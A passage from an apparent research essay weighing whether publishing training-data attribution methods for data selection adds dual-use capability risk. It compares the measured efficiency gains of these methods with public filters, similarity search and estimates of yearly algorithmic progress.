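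Others stressed that secrecy would hold back software tools, which get better because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things. A commenter quoted the view that getting capabilities six months early would be worth it if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

The record so far gives some support to publishing. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses H3, a model design whose developers drew on interpretability findings. In a later comment on it, Chan wrote that he knew of no real capability advance from such borrowing, and especially none that had lasted as models grew. He didn't take this as proof of safety. Few capability advances of any kind last, so the absence of lasting ones from interpretability is weak evidence, and a single one could have a very large effect. Christopher Potts would welcome more such advances, and in *Assessing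 skeptical views of interpretability research* he urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement.

Interpretability's record gives little reassurance about attribution, because better models were at most a by-product of interpretability research but are the stated purpose of DsDm and MATES. However, keeping attribution research secret would achieve less, because the main methods are already public and the Group-MATES code is open.

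The idea of a single technology tree also fits attribution only partly. An audit usually measures how a few documents affected a model, whereas selection discards most of a pool. Even MAGIC is less accurate for large removals than for small ones, so a method could become excellent for audits without selecting much better data. DsDm selected useful text with TRAK's rough scores, which are a poor guide to individual predictions, so a method could also be useful for selection without being accurate enough for audits. Anyone who argues that attribution is accurate enough for audits but too inaccurate to be dangerous needs to specify which kind of accuracy they mean.

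### Strong filters are public

One argument that attribution-based selection adds little dual-use risk is that people already have alternatives to it. DCLM's classifier, FineWeb-Edu, and the fastText scorer from *Predictive Data Selection* are all free to download.

Public release also lets people download finished scores without paying to compute them, as Luo and colleagues point out. A small group therefore starts with most of the known gain from filtering, at almost no cost.

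Leading laboratories are harder to assess, because they don't have to start from public filters and nobody outside knows what they have found. A laboratory with better filters than DCLM's may have less to gain from attribution, but it may also have attribution methods that work much better than the published ones. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues thought that laboratories already had good reasons to invest in the field, and guessed that accurate attribution on the largest models was two to five years away.

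The risk from attribution differs from the risk from publishing research on it. A laboratory that already has a better private method learns little from a new paper, even if attribution has greatly improved its models. Public results are a better guide to how much publication helps everyone else.

### The measured gain is modest

The best published attribution method raised the Core score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by about one point over DCLM's filtered text. Its largest reported reduction in training tokens, a factor of 1.75, was also measured against filtered text, so it is close to the gain that matters for dual-use risk, which is what attribution adds beyond filtering.

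Better estimators could increase the capability that attribution adds. MAGIC's correlations are well above TRAK's, and the Group-MATES experiment that measured group influence directly nearly doubled the gain over a short stretch of training. If that improvement held over a full run, attribution would add about as much as DCLM's classifier did, and this premise would need revising.

More accurate scores don't automatically give better data. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) reports a fine-tuning experiment that selected examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Dolly, a set of general instructions. The 1,000 examples with the highest influence scores were all GSM8K problems, nearly all of similar length. The model trained on them had the lowest training loss in the comparison but also the lowest accuracy on GSM8K, 26.3%, against 38.9% for random selection. That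 gap is about three times the typical variation between repeated training runs. The same scores clearly beat random selection once a further rule spread the choice across different groups of examples, so much of the benefit came from how the researchers used the scores.

The compute needed for attribution-based selection is falling faster than its capability gains are growing. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* cut the compute for selection by a factor of 3.4, with a moderate loss of accuracy, by recomputing only some gradients and reusing old ones for the rest. *Concept Influence* reports simple approximations that match standard influence functions and run more than 20 times faster, although they get worse when the data differ a lot from those used to set up the method.

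Computing attribution scores more efficiently can't change much for pretraining. At 1B-1x, selection with Group-MATES adds only about 7% to training compute, so even eliminating the scoring compute would save little. Efficiency matters more for fine-tuning, where scoring with LESS can take more compute than the training itself.

### Similarity search can also aim at a skill

Other methods can aim training data at a chosen ability without estimating influence, so attribution is less worrying than it would be if it were the only way. BETR and RDS+ compare meaning, while *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* uses signals from the neurons of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The neuron-based method reached a compute multiplier of up to 3.7 over random selection on XStoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story, and between 1.5 and 2.7 on HellaSwag,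 depending on the baseline.

All the evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks of reading, trivia, code and common sense. This is a weakness because the results may differ for skills that would enable serious harm. In fine-tuning, similarity search did well on code but less well on TyDiQA, where a useful example could be in a different language from the target. If useful examples for a harmful skill looked nothing like the skill itself, attribution might find text that similarity search misses. The published results don't show whether such a case exists.

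Average scores can also hide a large change in one ability. BETR's compute multiplier on PIQA was twice its average over the ten benchmarks it targeted, so a developer who checked only the average would have underestimated the effect on PIQA. This is evidence that targeting can have a large effect, but it doesn't show that attribution makes the effect larger.

A benchmark score is also only indirectly related to harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that, for biological misuse, access to information may not be a major barrier and stronger safeguards may apply at later stages. A better model raises the risk only to the extent that limited model ability was preventing misuse.

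### How the gain compares with yearly progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. It gives a sense of scale for any single improvement. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a one-time multiplier of m is worth

12 × ln m / ln g

months of progress. With m = 2 and g = 4, for example, that is six months.

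Estimates of g differ enormously:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 with the data and model size held fixed.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets this beside two other estimates that come out nearly the same.
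- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about 10 by direct observation, with individual cases from 2 to 400, and calls the method quite unreliable.
- Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is also about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how cheaply later models reach a level that others had already reached.

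The table converts four compute multipliers into months of progress at four of these rates.

| One-time gain | Multiplier | 1.6 a year | 3 a year | 10 a year | 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at other benchmarks, over DCLM's classifier | 1.2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Group-MATES over random selection from filtered text | 1.75 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| BETR aimed at the test benchmarks, over DCLM's classifier | 1.8 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
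| DCLM's classifier over no filter | 2.6 | 24 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

At most of these rates, attribution's best result on filtered text amounts to half a year or less. It amounts to more than a year only at the lowest estimate. These figures favor attribution, because 1.75 is the largest of the savings reported at three scales and excludes the compute used for selection.

Ho thinks that most software progress may come from better data, in which case the yearly rate already includes data selection. Attribution could then be one source of that progress, and adding its months to the total would count them twice. This problem with the comparison doesn't apply to Gundlach's 1.6, which excludes improvements in data.

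Efficiency gains also multiply the gains from better chips, better architectures and larger budgets, which is the best reason not to dismiss a small one. However, a single gain of 1.75 times is a one-time increase that leaves the yearly rate of improvement unchanged afterwards. Attribution would have to keep improving to raise that rate. If better estimators added 10% to efficiency every year, the total gain after five years would be a factor of about 1.6, which is still less than Group-MATES's best result. A new factor of 1.75 every year would multiply efficiency by more than 16 over the same period, but no published work suggests a trend like that.

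AI systems may also take over much of AI research and use each improvement to find the next one faster. Ho doubts that better software alone could cause runaway progress, because many known improvements have their full effect only when training compute grows too. But he says this limit may be weaker for improvements in data. If he is right, work on data selection could matter more then than we would expect from its current multipliers.

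### Large laboratories and smaller groups

The developers of the largest models are also increasing their training compute, by about fivefold a year according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Combined with an algorithmic gain of 2 to 6 times a year, this increases their effective compute by a factor of 10 to 30 a year. At that rate, a multiplier of 1.75 equals two to three months of growth. It is unknown whether the multiplier holds at that scale.

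A group with a fixed budget gets only the algorithmic part, and it may get less of that than the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that about a decade of new algorithms made training roughly 3,360 times more efficient at the scale of large 2023 models, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for a run of 10¹⁶ operations. Most of the gain came from the move to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage grows with compute. A factor of 20 in ten years is about 1.35 a year, so a multiplier of 1.75 equals nearly two years of progress at that rate.

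That calculation exaggerates the point, because a run of 10¹⁶ operations is about 24,000 times smaller than DCLM's 1B-1x scale and produces a model of no practical use. Its direction is probably right, though. The BETR experiments found that strict data selection helps small runs most, whereas new architectures help large runs most. Attribution may therefore do more, in relative terms, for a small group than for a leading laboratory.

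Cutting training compute by a factor of 1.75 doesn't necessarily make small groups dangerous, because a weak model trained with less compute is still weak. A group that wants a capable model would do better to fine-tune open weights, and word matching usually takes far less compute than attribution for selecting fine-tuning data. Small groups would gain most if someone else published a dataset selected by attribution, because they could use it without computing influence themselves.

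A developer or funder can roughly estimate the marginal risk for general capability, but not for narrow skills, because researchers have not tested attribution against a strong similarity method with the same target and total compute. They could run this test on harmless skills, including some whose useful training examples look nothing like the task. If attribution had a large and repeatable lead on those, that would be a good reason to reconsider how openly to publish new methods.
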